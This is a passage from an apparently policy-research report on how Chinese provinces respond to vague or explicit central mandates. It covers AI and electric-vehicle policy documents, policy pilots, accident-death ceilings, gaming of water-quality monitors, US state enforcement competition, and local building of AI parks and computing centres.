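The later paragraph expanded, restricted or reversed the earlier one in 9.7 per cent of national pairs, 7.6 per cent of ministerial pairs and 1.6 per cent of provincial pairs. Over a quarter of the provincial pairs came from Jilin, where only 0.5 per cent showed such a change, but excluding Jilin would raise the provincial figure only to about 2 per cent. Most of the gap between central and provincial pairs arises because a much larger share of the provincial pairs joined unrelated policies. Among pairs about the same policy, about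 half of the central ones and about a quarter of the provincial ones showed a change.

On paper, provinces mostly continued their AI policies while the centre revised its own. This fits poorly with the view that the centre stays steady while localities improvise, though a province can improvise a great deal in practice without reissuing a document. The share of pairs with changes also differed between provinces, at 15.5 per cent for Anhui and 8.4 per cent for Beijing.

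The method cannot show whether provinces' rules agree, because the coding instructions classify similar policies in different regions as unrelated. This is reasonable, since one city cannot amend another's rules. If Shanghai required a safety test and Jilin did not, their rules would count as two different policies.

### What provinces wrote

*Mapping the Local State* (Liu, 2026), a master's thesis at Duke University, compares four provinces with different economic traditions. Liu used a language model to code 1,123 electric-vehicle documents from these provinces. Jiangsu is known for interventionist planners, Zhejiang for private entrepreneurs, Guangdong for foreign investment and Anhui for state-owned firms. Earlier scholars had predicted that such provinces would favour different policies.

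Provinces mostly used similar mixes of policy tools. Once Liu excluded documents that only announced priorities, the issuing province explained just 2.3 per cent of the variation in the mix. Provinces also became more alike in their use of simple tools. The spread between them in their use of subsidies and other fiscal support, measured relative to the average, fell from 0.71 in 2009 to 0.22 in 2024, and their use of infrastructure policies also converged.

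Research funding remained the tool on which the provinces differed most. The gap showed no trend when 2025 was excluded, and it appeared to widen only because the data for that year were incomplete. Liu argues that the centre can standardise subsidies because any province can copy them, whereas funding research well takes expertise that only some provinces have.

In Liu's scheme, subsidies come with firm central targets and are easy to administer, while research funding comes with general encouragement and is hard to administer. The provinces may have differed over research because the mandate was vague, because the task was hard, or both, and comparing subsidies with research funding cannot separate these explanations.

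Battery recycling fits neither pattern. Liu counts it among the tasks for which the centre applied strong pressure, yet it appeared in only 11 per cent of documents, compared with 35 per cent for core components and 31 per cent for charging. Guangdong, which has a large battery industry, paid it more attention, but the other provinces largely neglected it. Recycling protects people from pollution but does less for growth than a factory or a charging network, so the theory of competing local officials would predict this neglect. The provinces that neglected recycling were fairly consistent with one another, but that consistency did not protect people living near discarded batteries.

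Liu also found vague wording in the provinces' own documents. About 29 per cent promised support for "leading enterprises", and 92 per cent of those named no company. Liu interprets this as a way to show loyalty to Beijing without backing a firm that might fail. Some of this vagueness may be ordinary good practice, since a subsidy scheme open to any qualified company has no reason to name one.

Liu's results on convergence provide little evidence about safety rules. The coding scheme includes a category for technical standards and safety audits, but the thesis tests convergence only for tools that distribute resources, such as subsidies, tax breaks and research grants. It also records whether a document used a tool but not how generously, so a small subsidy counts the same as a large one. The four provinces are among the more successful in the industry, and Liu cautions that the pattern may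 not hold in poorer regions or in a field such as biotechnology, where governments find it harder to pick winners.

Provinces departed further from the centre in their plans for AI. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, gathered 580 provincial documents from 2017 to 2022 and compared provincial plans with the 2017 national plan. "National security" appears eight times in the national plan and four times in all the provincial documents they compared with it. Terms for international competition appear 14 times in the national plan and 11 times in the provincial documents. Defence appears 11 times in the national plan and 14 times in the provincial documents, mainly because Shaanxi, Sichuan and Jilin have large military industries to promote.

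The provinces' economic ambitions were much closer to the central government's, and often exceeded them. The national plan set a 2020 output target of 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry. The provinces' targets added up to about 432 billion, although only about half of them had set any. Beijing's city government alone aimed for about 112 billion. Khanal and colleagues estimated some of these figures from targets for later years. Anhui justified acting on the grounds that other provinces had already published plans to gain an advantage in regional competition.

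Khanal and colleagues counted references to national security and defence, so their results don't show that the provinces ignored AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Provinces have little responsibility for defence and may have left it out because of a normal division of work. The targets are better evidence, because they show that local governments took up the goal that was easiest to measure and set it higher.

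### From wording to conduct

None of these studies can establish that a document's wording caused what local officials did. Beijing may write vaguely about a technology because nobody understands it yet, and the same ignorance may lead provinces to adopt different rules. Vague wording and differing provincial rules would then appear together even if the wording had no effect.

To look for causal effects, Liu tested whether policy changed after two national decisions. The tools provinces used showed no statistically significant change after a 2016 subsidy reform. Research support grew faster after a 2020 national industry plan. But each test used only seven yearly observations, and the second covered the Covid-19 pandemic, so Liu treats the results as associations.

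Beijing also gives instructions outside policy documents. Ang lists speeches, state press editorials, visits and personal letters among the other channels. A visiting minister may tell an official exactly what a vague directive means, and coders who read only the directive would then overestimate how much freedom that official had.

The studies also do not record inspections, fines or accidents, so they cannot measure how consistent enforcement or protection is. The centre called for battery recycling and most provinces barely mentioned it, but Liu measured what provinces wrote, not how many batteries they recycled.

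### Whether safety is a vague subject

Public security has the highest share of red directives in Ang's counts, but it mainly concerns crime and political order, so this doesn't show that China's directives on safety in general are clear. Directives on AI belong to new industries, the vaguest domain. The few early prohibitions there concerned internet content that the leadership considered subversive, which fits her view that leaders set clear limits where they see a threat to stability. They may not see harm to the users of a new product as such a threat until something goes badly wrong.

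The Hangzhou directive makes safety a condition of the trial but leaves the province to define it. The State Council told the province to control the trial's risks and to guarantee network security, the security of transactions and the quality and safety of traded goods. The passage does not specify which goods were too dangerous, what a website had to do or who would be liable. One directive cannot show how common such vagueness is, but the wording closely matches what theory would predict for leaders who want both growth and caution.

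Sun and colleagues counted a paragraph as a directive only if it gave officials a task, so they excluded rules that apply only to companies or individuals. A rule requiring developers to test an AI system before release would not count, however precise it was. Their finding that technology policy is flexible therefore describes what Beijing tells its ministries and cities. It does not show how flexible Beijing's demands on companies are, which is a large gap in the evidence.

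Beijing could therefore be vague with cities while being clear with companies. It might tell a city to develop AI in whatever way suits local conditions but give every developer the same list of tests. The text of the safety rules would then be the same everywhere, and only enforcement could differ between cities. But rules for companies can be vague too, as the order to spread "positive energy" showed. Researchers have to read these rules to judge how clear they are, because the counts of directives leave most of them out.

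## Statistical studies of local pilots and safety targets

Economists have used budgets, accident counts, factory emissions and enforcement records to study what officials did, not only what they wrote. Their studies provide evidence on whether vague mandates let the central government learn from local trials, and whether clear targets would protect people better.

### Where Beijing tests its policies

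*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) examines nearly every policy pilot that China's central government has coordinated since 1980. According to a 2021 version of the paper, Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents containing the Chinese terms for "experimentation points" or "experimental zones" and grouped them by theme into 633 pilots. Typically a ministry published general guidelines, and each participating local government responded with its own plan. Pilots lasted 2.25 years on average. About 54 per cent became national policy, and most of the rest stopped expanding without any announcement.

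The National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the important pilots, says that test sites should be fairly representative of the country. Wang and Yang tested this by comparing income per person at each pilot's sites with income in places that did not take part, using figures from the year before the pilot began. Where provinces had picked the cities or counties, they compared these only with others in the same province. The sites were richer in 80.7 per cent of pilots, compared with about half if officials had chosen them at random. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in 50.5 per cent of pilots, compared with about 10 per cent expected under random selection. For example, the carbon trading trial that began in 2011 took place in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and four other relatively developed places, and went national ten years later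 without a second round of trials.

One innocent reason to start with rich places is that they may have better administrators, who can manage a complicated trial and give a clearer signal of whether the policy works. But pilots run by a single ministry favoured rich places slightly more than those that needed several ministries to cooperate. Another is that Beijing might care less about a fair test when it has already decided to adopt a policy. But the bias was larger in pilots that Wang and Yang classed as uncertain, because the centre had set no timetable for national adoption beforehand, than in those with a timetable.

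They attribute nearly half of the bias to politics. City leaders with better promotion prospects took part in more pilots. They had reason to, since officials who joined a successful pilot had a 22.3 per cent higher probability of promotion, though joining a failed one brought no such gain. Provinces where a new minister had previously worked received 28.8 per cent more of the ministry's pilots. Cities with recent unrest were less likely to become test sites, probably because Beijing wanted to avoid trouble.

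### What Beijing learns from them

Local officials also worked harder during a trial than they otherwise would have. Wang and Yang matched pilots to categories of county spending, such as agriculture or infrastructure, and compared a county's spending in the pilot's category with its spending in other categories and with what other counties spent in the same category that year. Each extra pilot raised spending in its category by about 5 per cent, and by more where leaders had stronger career incentives. Counties that adopted the policy later, when it became national, did not raise spending in the same way.

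None of this would mislead Beijing if it allowed for the extra money and the favourable sites. To test whether it did, Wang and Yang looked for windfalls unrelated to the policy on trial. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building, and how much they earn depends partly on how flat their land is and on national interest rates. When these factors doubled a participating county's land revenue, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. When a city's new Party secretary had career incentives one standard deviation stronger than the previous secretary's, the chance rose by 7.1 points. These errors are moderate against an average adoption rate of 54 per cent, but they suggest that Beijing gave policies credit for the wealth and ambition of the places that tried them.

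Policies had 74 per cent less effect on local economic growth in the places that adopted them at national roll-out than at the pilot sites. The places that gained most resembled the pilot sites in income and public finances. A rule developed in rich cities may therefore protect people much less in poor counties, even if its text is the same everywhere, although Wang and Yang measured growth, not safety.

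One long pilot shows how the choice of sites can hide a policy's drawbacks. From 2003 Beijing let provinces deal directly with some counties, bypassing the cities between them. The first counties were much richer than average, and rich counties grew faster under the reform. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, which did worse. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform to the whole country would have had no net effect on growth. Beijing ended the pilot in 2015 without adopting it nationally. That may have been the right decision, but by then the pilot had run for more than a decade and included more than a thousand counties.

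These results weaken the claim that vagueness lets the centre learn, but they do not refute it. Wang and Yang did not measure how vague the guidelines were. The closest substitutes are the lack of a timetable and the decision, in about 40 per cent of pilots, to let local governments volunteer. Pilot sites were less representative in both cases, so the evidence was weakest where Beijing knew least and left the most to local governments. Still, Beijing dropped almost half of the policies it tried, which would have been harder after imposing them nationwide. Wang and Yang note that they did not compare pilots with having no pilots. In the four-province example, officials lost the benefit of a trial by misreporting it. In these pilots, officials could mislead the centre even with accurate figures, because the figures came from unrepresentative places making an unusual effort.

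The pilots in this study had also already won central approval, so the study leaves out the earliest local improvisation. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) cover more of it in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, which traces 115,679 policy keywords through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. They found that about 80 per cent of new policy ideas appeared first at the local level, and that nearly a quarter of those later reached national pilots or directives. This is good evidence that Beijing takes up ideas it did not ask for. It is less clear that Beijing takes up the best ones, because the rate at which other cities adopted a policy fell by about 40 per cent once the politician who had created it left office. Cities whose leaders were career rivals were also less likely to learn from each other.

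After 2013 the balance of power shifted towards Beijing. Local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word, and promotion went to officials who complied quickly rather than those who innovated. This is compatible with Ang's finding that vague directives peaked in 2015, because an official who expects a reward for compliance can copy a vague directive without clarifying it. Local rules would then have the same wording across the country, but inspectors would still have to guess what they required.

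Luo and colleagues estimate that this centralisation did more than four times as much economic harm as good. Industrial policies that came from the top were 18 to 22 per cent less well matched to local industry, and some provinces built wind farms where there was little wind. They also found that competition among local officials distorted the spread of policies under the older, looser system, though this did less harm. Their estimates cover output, exports and patents. The argument for local variation is weaker for safety rules, because a limit on a poisonous chemical is useful wherever people drink the water.

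### Ceilings on accidental deaths

Beijing has given provinces explicit limits on accidental deaths, at work and elsewhere. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, studied a 2004 programme that gave each province "death ceilings", a maximum number of deaths for each category of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion.

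Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the death ceiling in every category, with reported deaths bunched just under it, which they call suggestive of manipulation. If provinces were honestly trying to stay below their ceilings, luck should put about as many totals just above as just below. A province with a ceiling of 200 deaths, for example, might end the year with 196 or 204. Some of the bunching could be real, because a governor close to the limit in December might close dangerous mines until January, which would save lives. But closures alone seem unlikely to explain why so many totals fall so narrowly under the limit.

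The ceilings may still have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials incentives for safety, which Fisman and Wang interpret as a sign that pressure at one level of government works better when the level below is also under pressure. But these declines come from the same kind of official count as the suspicious totals, and city officials with more at stake had more reason both to prevent deaths and to hide them. Fisman said in an interview with the American Economic Association that anyone who sets a target for safety inspectors should expect both responses.

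False figures do further damage if the centre believes them. Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang (2016), in *The Limits of Meritocracy*, studied how mayors enforced the one-child policy, another area where Beijing wanted definite results. Mayors who reported better enforcement were more likely to be promoted, but performance on a second measure, which mayors could not manipulate, did not predict promotion. They conclude that the government did want to promote capable people but underestimated how easily mayors could misreport. A clear safety target could likewise lead Beijing to promote the officials who are best at concealing accidents.

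### Upstream and downstream of a monitor

Officials can also game a target without falsifying anything. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) shows this with the monitoring stations that China built along its main rivers. The stations served mainly scientific purposes in the 1990s, but in 2003 the environment ministry gave the state-controlled ones explicit water-quality targets, and the readings began to count towards local leaders' promotion. A station detects only pollution that flows down to it, so a factory just upstream worsens the reading while an identical factory just downstream does not affect it.

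He and colleagues compared factories on the two sides of 161 stations, using production records for 17,726 firms and emissions records for 9,797 polluters between 2000 and 2007. Engineers had placed the stations according to the depth, speed and width of the river, and before 2003 the firms on each side were similar in size, profit and productivity. Any gap between the two sides that appeared afterwards was therefore probably due to how officials treated the firms.

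Polluters just upstream emitted 52 to 57 per cent less organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand, than those just downstream. They had installed about one more wastewater treatment system each and ran their plants for roughly 200 fewer hours a year. Their productivity was at least 24 per cent lower, a gap equal to about two years of productivity growth for Chinese manufacturers at the time. They also paid higher pollution fees, even though the downstream firms emitted more.

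Several findings suggest that officials' career concerns caused the productivity gap. The gap was close to zero from 2000 to 2002, appeared in 2003, and was absent in industries that do not pollute. By an unwritten rule, city leaders lose their chance of promotion at about 57, and the gap was small and statistically insignificant under leaders near or past that age. Firms more than five kilometres upstream were hardly affected, because their pollution mostly disperses before it reaches the station.

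A clear target made enforcement better on average but less consistent. Factories a few kilometres apart faced the same written standards and often the same local government, but officials enforced those standards strictly on one side of a monitoring station and laxly on the other. Before 2003 enforcement had been more even because it was weak everywhere. China's water readings had been getting slightly worse until 2002, and over the next five years they improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale. Industrial emissions of organic pollution fell by 27.6 per cent between 2000 and 2007. These national trends may have other causes, but people who lived far from any station probably benefited too.

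The timing also suggests that a numerical target is not enough unless officials face consequences for missing it. China's five-year plan for 2001 to 2005 already called for a 10 per cent cut in organic pollution, but emissions stayed flat until officials' careers depended on pollution readings.

Technicians tested the water by hand at some stations, while automatic stations sent their data straight to Beijing and were harder to tamper with. The gap between upstream and downstream firms was significantly larger at the automatic stations. Officials who could not alter the readings had to make the upstream factories cleaner, but the downstream factories still escaped this pressure. Better measurement solved only part of the problem because each station measures pollution in one place, which gives officials a strong incentive to concentrate their efforts there.

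Targets that covered only one pollutant or one stretch of river tended to shift the harm elsewhere. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues, 2016) found that rules that were stricter on some parts of the Yangtze than others pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste harmed more people on the way to the sea. The rules also concentrated on organic pollution, so officials had little incentive to reduce other, more harmful pollutants. Research by Cai, Chen and Gong, cited by He and colleagues, showed that Chinese provinces allowed more polluting production in their furthest downstream counties, where the river carries the waste to a neighbour, much like the two-province example.

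### Whether American states relax enforcement together

American environmental law offers a test of the race to the bottom under clear central rules. Federal statutes set pollution standards, but state agencies do much of the enforcement, so a state that wants to attract factories can inspect less without changing the standard. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) used annual data on state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000 to estimate whether each state's enforcement changed in response to enforcement in the states it competed with for investment.

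The theory predicts that a state that enforces more strictly than its rivals will relax to avoid losing factories to them, but that a state that is already laxer has no reason to tighten when its rivals do. Konisky found strong evidence that states reacted to their rivals, but in both directions. In Konisky's dissertation, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, a national survey of senior state regulators also supported the finding that states respond to one another, and some states weakened enforcement under competition while others strengthened it.

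Konisky explains in a follow-up paper that other researchers have found each of the possible patterns. The economists Fredriksson and Millimet studied manufacturers' spending on pollution control and found that states followed stricter neighbours but ignored laxer ones. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, studied how strictly states regulated surface mining and found the reverse.

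| Study | What it measured | Did states follow laxer rivals? | Did they follow stricter rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Manufacturers' spending on pollution control | No | Yes |
| Konisky | Enforcement of federal air, water and waste laws | Yes | Yes |
| Woods | Enforcement of surface-mining rules | Yes | No |

The three studies measured different things, so mining may simply differ from manufacturing. Konisky's follow-up, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007), tested another explanation, that states had most to fear from competition if their economies were small, slow-growing or heavily polluting, or if their industries could easily move. Only the size of the economy made any difference, and the evidence for that was modest. In several cases, the only states that responded to their rivals were those that, by this reasoning,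 had the least to fear. In all such studies, enforcement in neighbouring states can fall together without any copying, because they share recessions and cuts in federal grants.

A later study of laws rather than enforcement found clearer signs of a race to the bottom. Many states have passed "no more stringent" laws, which forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods 2021) used differences in when and how broadly states adopted these laws, and concluded that economic competition between states drove their spread. As more states adopt such laws, their rules become more alike and residents lose the chance of stricter ones, though states still have to meet the federal minimum.

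### Rarer harms

These studies are probably a better guide to how officials would behave under AI safety rules than to how large the effects would be. Officials who want promotion would still have reason to make a trial look good, so results from an AI pilot zone in a rich city may overstate the policy's benefits, though perhaps not by 74 per cent. Measuring harm would be much harder. Fisman and Wang could detect manipulation because accidental deaths are common enough for provinces to come close to their ceilings, whereas a province might go ten years without a severe AI accident whether its rules were careful or careless. A government that wanted a numerical target would have to count something else, such as systems tested or incidents reported, and a low number of reported incidents could mean either that systems were safe or that companies were not reporting. Harm from AI is also harder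 to trace to a place than pollution, which can be followed upstream to a factory. A faulty medical chatbot may injure patients in many provinces and belong to a company in another, whose officials would have little to gain from finding the fault.

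## Case study of Chinese AI parks and computing centres

The officials in the pollution studies had a water reading to improve, but in AI Beijing has mostly set growth targets, which local governments have pursued by building AI parks and computing centres. An AI park is a district where a local government offers AI companies land, buildings, subsidies or computing power. A computing centre is a data centre that supplies computing power for AI, and in China local governments often help fund it. Chinese cities have opened many of both since 2017, and by 2025 Beijing was warning them against building too much.

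### A national plan that followed local ones

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, published in July 2017, called for China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 with a core AI industry worth more than 400 billion yuan, and lead the world by 2030 with one worth more than 1 trillion. The plan was much less specific about methods. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng 2020) calls it a slogan that leaders kept vague so that provinces and companies could fit their own interests into it. Even the targets in yuan were loose, because nobody had clearly distinguished the core AI industry from the wider "AI-related" one.

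Fourteen provinces issued a total of 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan appeared, and all 14 issued more afterwards. Zeng found that many of the later documents were older plans with a new label, which helped provinces get central support for things they already intended to do. The fact that more than 20 provinces had AI policies by the end of 2018 is therefore weaker evidence of Beijing's influence than it seems. The national plan probably gave provinces more to gain from a competition that had already begun.

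Local governments competed for the same companies, investors and engineers. Provinces offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies. In 2018, at least eight provinces and cities held AI conferences and competed for the same famous entrepreneurs as guests. Ten provinces set 2020 targets for the AI-related industry that added up to 2 trillion yuan, twice the national target. As more local governments competed for investment, the total invested in Chinese AI companies fell from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019.

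Some of the announced spending was for show. Nesta cites a $15 billion AI fund in Tianjin that outsiders compared with American research budgets, although the sum was neither annual nor focused on research, and the city had not actually paid it out. Companies also took advantage of the loose wording. Zeng quotes a Deloitte estimate that at least 90 per cent of China's AI companies were not really AI companies and used the label to get state funding. That share is too high to take literally, but a city that pays for "AI" without defining it will attract such firms.

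### Hangzhou's AI Town

Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek, opened its AI Town in Yuhang district in July 2017, the same month as the national plan, so the city must have started preparing well before. *算力超市，让用户省钱又省心* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, gives an example of what a small business can get in the district today. Shao Shengxi runs a one-person company that uses AI to find foreign customers for Chinese factories. AI let him serve 100 factories alone, but computing became his largest expense. In April 2026 he passed a review by his neighbourhood office and received a free desk and vouchers that pay for his use of AI models.

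Hangzhou also runs a platform that pools computing power from 25 partners and resells it. The deputy general manager of the company behind the platform told People's Daily that its prices were 10 to 15 per cent below the market's, before vouchers. He said it had found capacity within a day for a film effects company after large providers had quoted two or three weeks. The platform served more than 130 smaller companies in its first year and a half, a useful but modest number for a city of Hangzhou's size.

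Larger companies can get more support. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, Hangzhou pays 1 million yuan to a developer that releases an open-source model, which anyone can download, and 5 million yuan for products that serve manufacturing and heavy industry. The city is also setting up a $13 billion fund. Other cities can copy these payments, but they cannot easily copy Zhejiang University, which trains many of Hangzhou's engineers, or Alibaba, which founded a research laboratory with the university and the province in 2017. Liu found the same limit in provincial policy on electric vehicles.

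Starting in 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology designated Hangzhou, Beijing, Shanghai and other cities as national pilot zones for AI. The designation is another thing for cities to compete for, and these early choices fit Wang and Yang's finding that policy pilots go mostly to rich places.

Many other cities have AI parks, but counting them is difficult. Qingdao's opened in February 2023 inside the existing Qingdao International Innovation Park, according to Qingdao Evening News (2024). If a city can create an AI park within an existing technology park, the total depends on what counts as a new park. Computing centres are easier to count because they contain machines. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026) reports that the National Data Administration counted more than 500 in use in June 2026 and nearly 400 more planned or under construction. These figures don't give the number of AI parks,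 since parks and computing centres may exist without each other.

### Bidding with computing power

As AI models grew, computing power became what companies most wanted from a city. In December 2023, the National Development and Reform Commission encouraged local governments to issue vouchers, which typically refund 30 to 60 per cent of a company's spending on rented computing time. Many cities did so within two years. Huxiu's *当算力变成消费券* (2026) gives the voucher terms in several cities, and two articles in China's official statistics newspaper, by Lian (2026) and by Zhang and Xu (2026), describe packages in Hohhot and Jiujiang.

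| Place | Offer | Reported condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 600 million yuan of vouchers a year | None given | Huxiu |
| Jiang'an district, Wuhan | 50 million yuan a year for several kinds of voucher | Revenue of 5 million yuan in the previous year, or 20 staff | Huxiu |
| Baoding | Up to 300,000 yuan per company | Yearly computing purchases above 300,000 yuan | Huxiu |
| Beijing | 40 per cent of costs on Chinese-made computing power, 30 per cent on foreign | Origin of the computing power | American Affairs |
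| Hohhot | 128 million yuan a year, including 50 million in computing vouchers, and a 3 billion yuan fund | None given | Lian |
| Jiujiang | Computing subsidies, electricity rebates and a 2 billion yuan fund | None given | Zhang and Xu |

Hohhot, a regional capital on the northern grasslands, and Jiujiang, a river port more than a thousand kilometres to the south, offer nearly the same policy packages. *Competition in the computing power investment sector intensifies* (2026), published by the Chinese trade site Investment Promotion Network, describes how such copying happens. A manufacturing city near Shanghai introduced computing vouchers because its neighbours had, although it had few AI companies and little need for computing power. Companies claimed few of the vouchers.

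The city's decision made sense from its own point of view. Suppose a company is worth 10 to whichever of two cities attracts it, and a subsidy would cost the winning city 4. If neither city offers the subsidy, each has an even chance of attracting the company and an expected gain of 5. If only one offers it, that city gains 6 and the other gains nothing. If both offer it, each has an expected gain of 3. Both therefore offer the subsidy, and together they are 4 worse off than if they had agreed not to.

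In the earlier example of the two provinces, lax rules harmed the public. Here the 4 goes to the company, which may spend it on something useful or on very little. According to the trade site, some companies set up shell subsidiaries to collect subsidies while keeping their staff and technology elsewhere, and officials eager to report new investment checked them less carefully. Huxiu adds that companies can inflate their use of computing power to claim more, and that the size requirements exclude most teams of fewer than ten people.

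### Why cities built their own centres

One reason for a city to build a computing centre is that vouchers are worth more to it if companies spend them locally, and many voucher schemes require companies to use local platforms. Another is the way superiors judge officials. Huxiu reports that local governments count investment, server racks and theoretical capacity, while operators care about hours sold and the cost of each task. A city can therefore count a centre without customers as a success.

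The end of China's property boom gave cities another reason to build computing centres. A commentary in Caixin Global, *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026), describes local governments using subsidies and special bonds to build them in the hope that they will replace property as a source of growth. In 2024, public bodies and companies across the country invited bids for 458 computing centre projects. Dong'e, a county in Shandong, planned one costing 1.5 billion yuan. By 2026, 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities had named AI in their plans for the next five years.

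Beijing shares responsibility for the building boom. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set yearly goals for expanding computing power up to 2025 in its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*. According to American Affairs, a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan usually requires provinces to commit their own money before they can receive any. The boom was therefore a response to quite definite signals to expand and much vaguer ones about where to build, for whom and with what equipment.

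### How much capacity is idle

Articles about the glut often state that China uses less than 30 per cent of its AI computing capacity. The Investment Promotion Network gives this figure without citing a source, next to its account of a May 2026 warning from Xinhua, the state news agency. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) traces similar numbers to a Science and Technology Daily report on a single centre in western China, an average of about 30 per cent estimated by the research institute of the server maker Inspur, and a range of 20 to 30 per cent that sources gave Reuters for some data centres.

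An official figure is somewhat higher, at 36.8 per cent. Huxiu reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, found that customers used 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion card-hours that domestic AI computing facilities supplied in 2025. A card-hour is one AI processor available for one hour. The CAICT figure is the best national one, but it probably does not cover the whole country. About 430,000 processors running all year would supply 3.8 billion card-hours, while Huxiu puts yearly demand for Chinese-made AI chips alone at more than 4.2 million. If the count leaves out clusters that large companies run for themselves, the national rate is higher. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost none of the company's cards were idle.

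Utilisation figures depend on the measure used as well as on which centres are covered. A computing centre in western China described in Science and Technology Daily had filled less than half of its racks, and its installed servers were running at less than 30 per cent of capacity. It was therefore using less than 15 per cent of the capacity it had room for, yet it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate.

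Beijing's own target used the most flattering of these measures. A 2022 national programme required new data centre zones to fill at least 65 per cent of their racks on average, according to Yan (2024), in *长三角枢纽算力电力协同机制研究*. By June 2026 the rate for all computing facilities nationwide, including ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, was 71.4 per cent. A city could meet the target by installing machines and leaving them idle. The water monitoring stations had a similar weakness.

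Duplication is only one cause of idle machines. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, blames incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak links between suppliers and customers, and also reports a shortage of advanced capacity. Training a large general model takes a cluster of about ten thousand cards, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), so a small city's centre cannot do that work even when it is idle. Fine-tuning small models or running trained ones takes far fewer cards. But CAICT names centres led by local governments and state-owned companies as the ones that most need to become more useful, which suggests that cities' choices about what to build are also part of the problem.

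Empty computing centres lose value faster than empty factories. Operators usually write off AI chips over four or five years, and a new generation arrives roughly every two years. A centre that spends two years looking for customers has used up two fifths of a five-year write-off period before it earns anything.

### Beijing's corrections

The central government knew about vacant data centres before the AI boom. In February 2022 it launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to move computing work from the crowded coast to western provinces with cheap power and cool weather. It named eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. An official at the State Information Centre told Yang and He (2022), in *释放发展潜能 "东数西算"算力向西火热挺进*, that one of the programme's original purposes was to reduce vacancy in central and western data centres. He proposed that eastern and western cities share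 the tax revenue and the credit for economic output. Without such a deal, an eastern city that sends computing work to a western province such as Gansu gives up both.

By the summer of 2025 the glut of computing power was large enough for the state planner to begin a nationwide review. Reuters (2025) reported that thousands of data centres backed by local governments had caused the glut, and that Beijing wanted a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus. Xi Jinping cautioned against excessive local investment in AI that July. In August the State Council issued AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It called for AI to reach 70 per cent adoption in these areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though cities would still have to decide what counted as adoption.

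That same week Zhang Kailin, an official at the planning agency, told reporters that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" and that provinces should build on their own strengths, Fortune reported. He did not specify which part of the industry needed restraint, and at the same briefing the agency said vouchers would continue, according to Nurmamat in *China doubles down on AI*. This mandate was also vague. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether a third computing centre in their province was disorderly, and a mayor could read the briefing as permission to continue as long as projects were better justified by local strengths.

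Later instructions were firmer. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, calls on governments to coordinate where computing infrastructure goes and to build it in an orderly way. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China interprets this as Beijing taking back authority over where capacity is built. The plan also continues a national network that would send work to underused centres. In the same month, the industry ministry told local authorities to experiment with "computing supermarkets", platforms like Hangzhou's where small firms can buy the computing power they need.

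Some local governments found ways around the central rules, which already required approvals and technical standards for new centres and steered them towards the hubs. According to the Investment Promotion Network, some cities had private firms build and lease out the centres in exchange for help in attracting investment. Others told state-owned companies to buy the servers without formally building a centre. The head of one such company said this helped to get around the guidance. The state-owned companies bore the risk, because the subsidies went to the AI firms that used the machines.

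The warnings have not stopped construction. In the year to June 2026 China's AI computing capacity grew by 177 per cent. Some of the growth came from private companies with plenty of customers, and local governments had probably committed to many of the other projects before the warnings. But on 25 November 2026 the Study Times, a Party newspaper, was still warning cities not to rush in. A day later Yicai's editorial *以市场化机制解决算力供给结构性矛盾* (2026) blamed the distorted incentives of local governments. It argued that state-backed companies had borrowed to build computing centres as if they were toll roads with a steady income, when nobody yet knew what kind of computing customers would want.

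### Waste or specialisation

On a more favourable reading, competition has sorted regions into useful roles. Inner Mongolia is the best example. Its computing capacity grew from 94,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second) at the end of 2024 to 363,000 in August 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *世界算力竞逐，内蒙古何以崛起？* (2026). Companies came for wind and solar power, low electricity prices, a cold climate and short distances to Beijing. In the city of Ulanqab, the data centre company VNET started building in March 2024 and delivered its first capacity that October. Its customers impose heavy penalties for late delivery, so there was demand before the buildings were finished.

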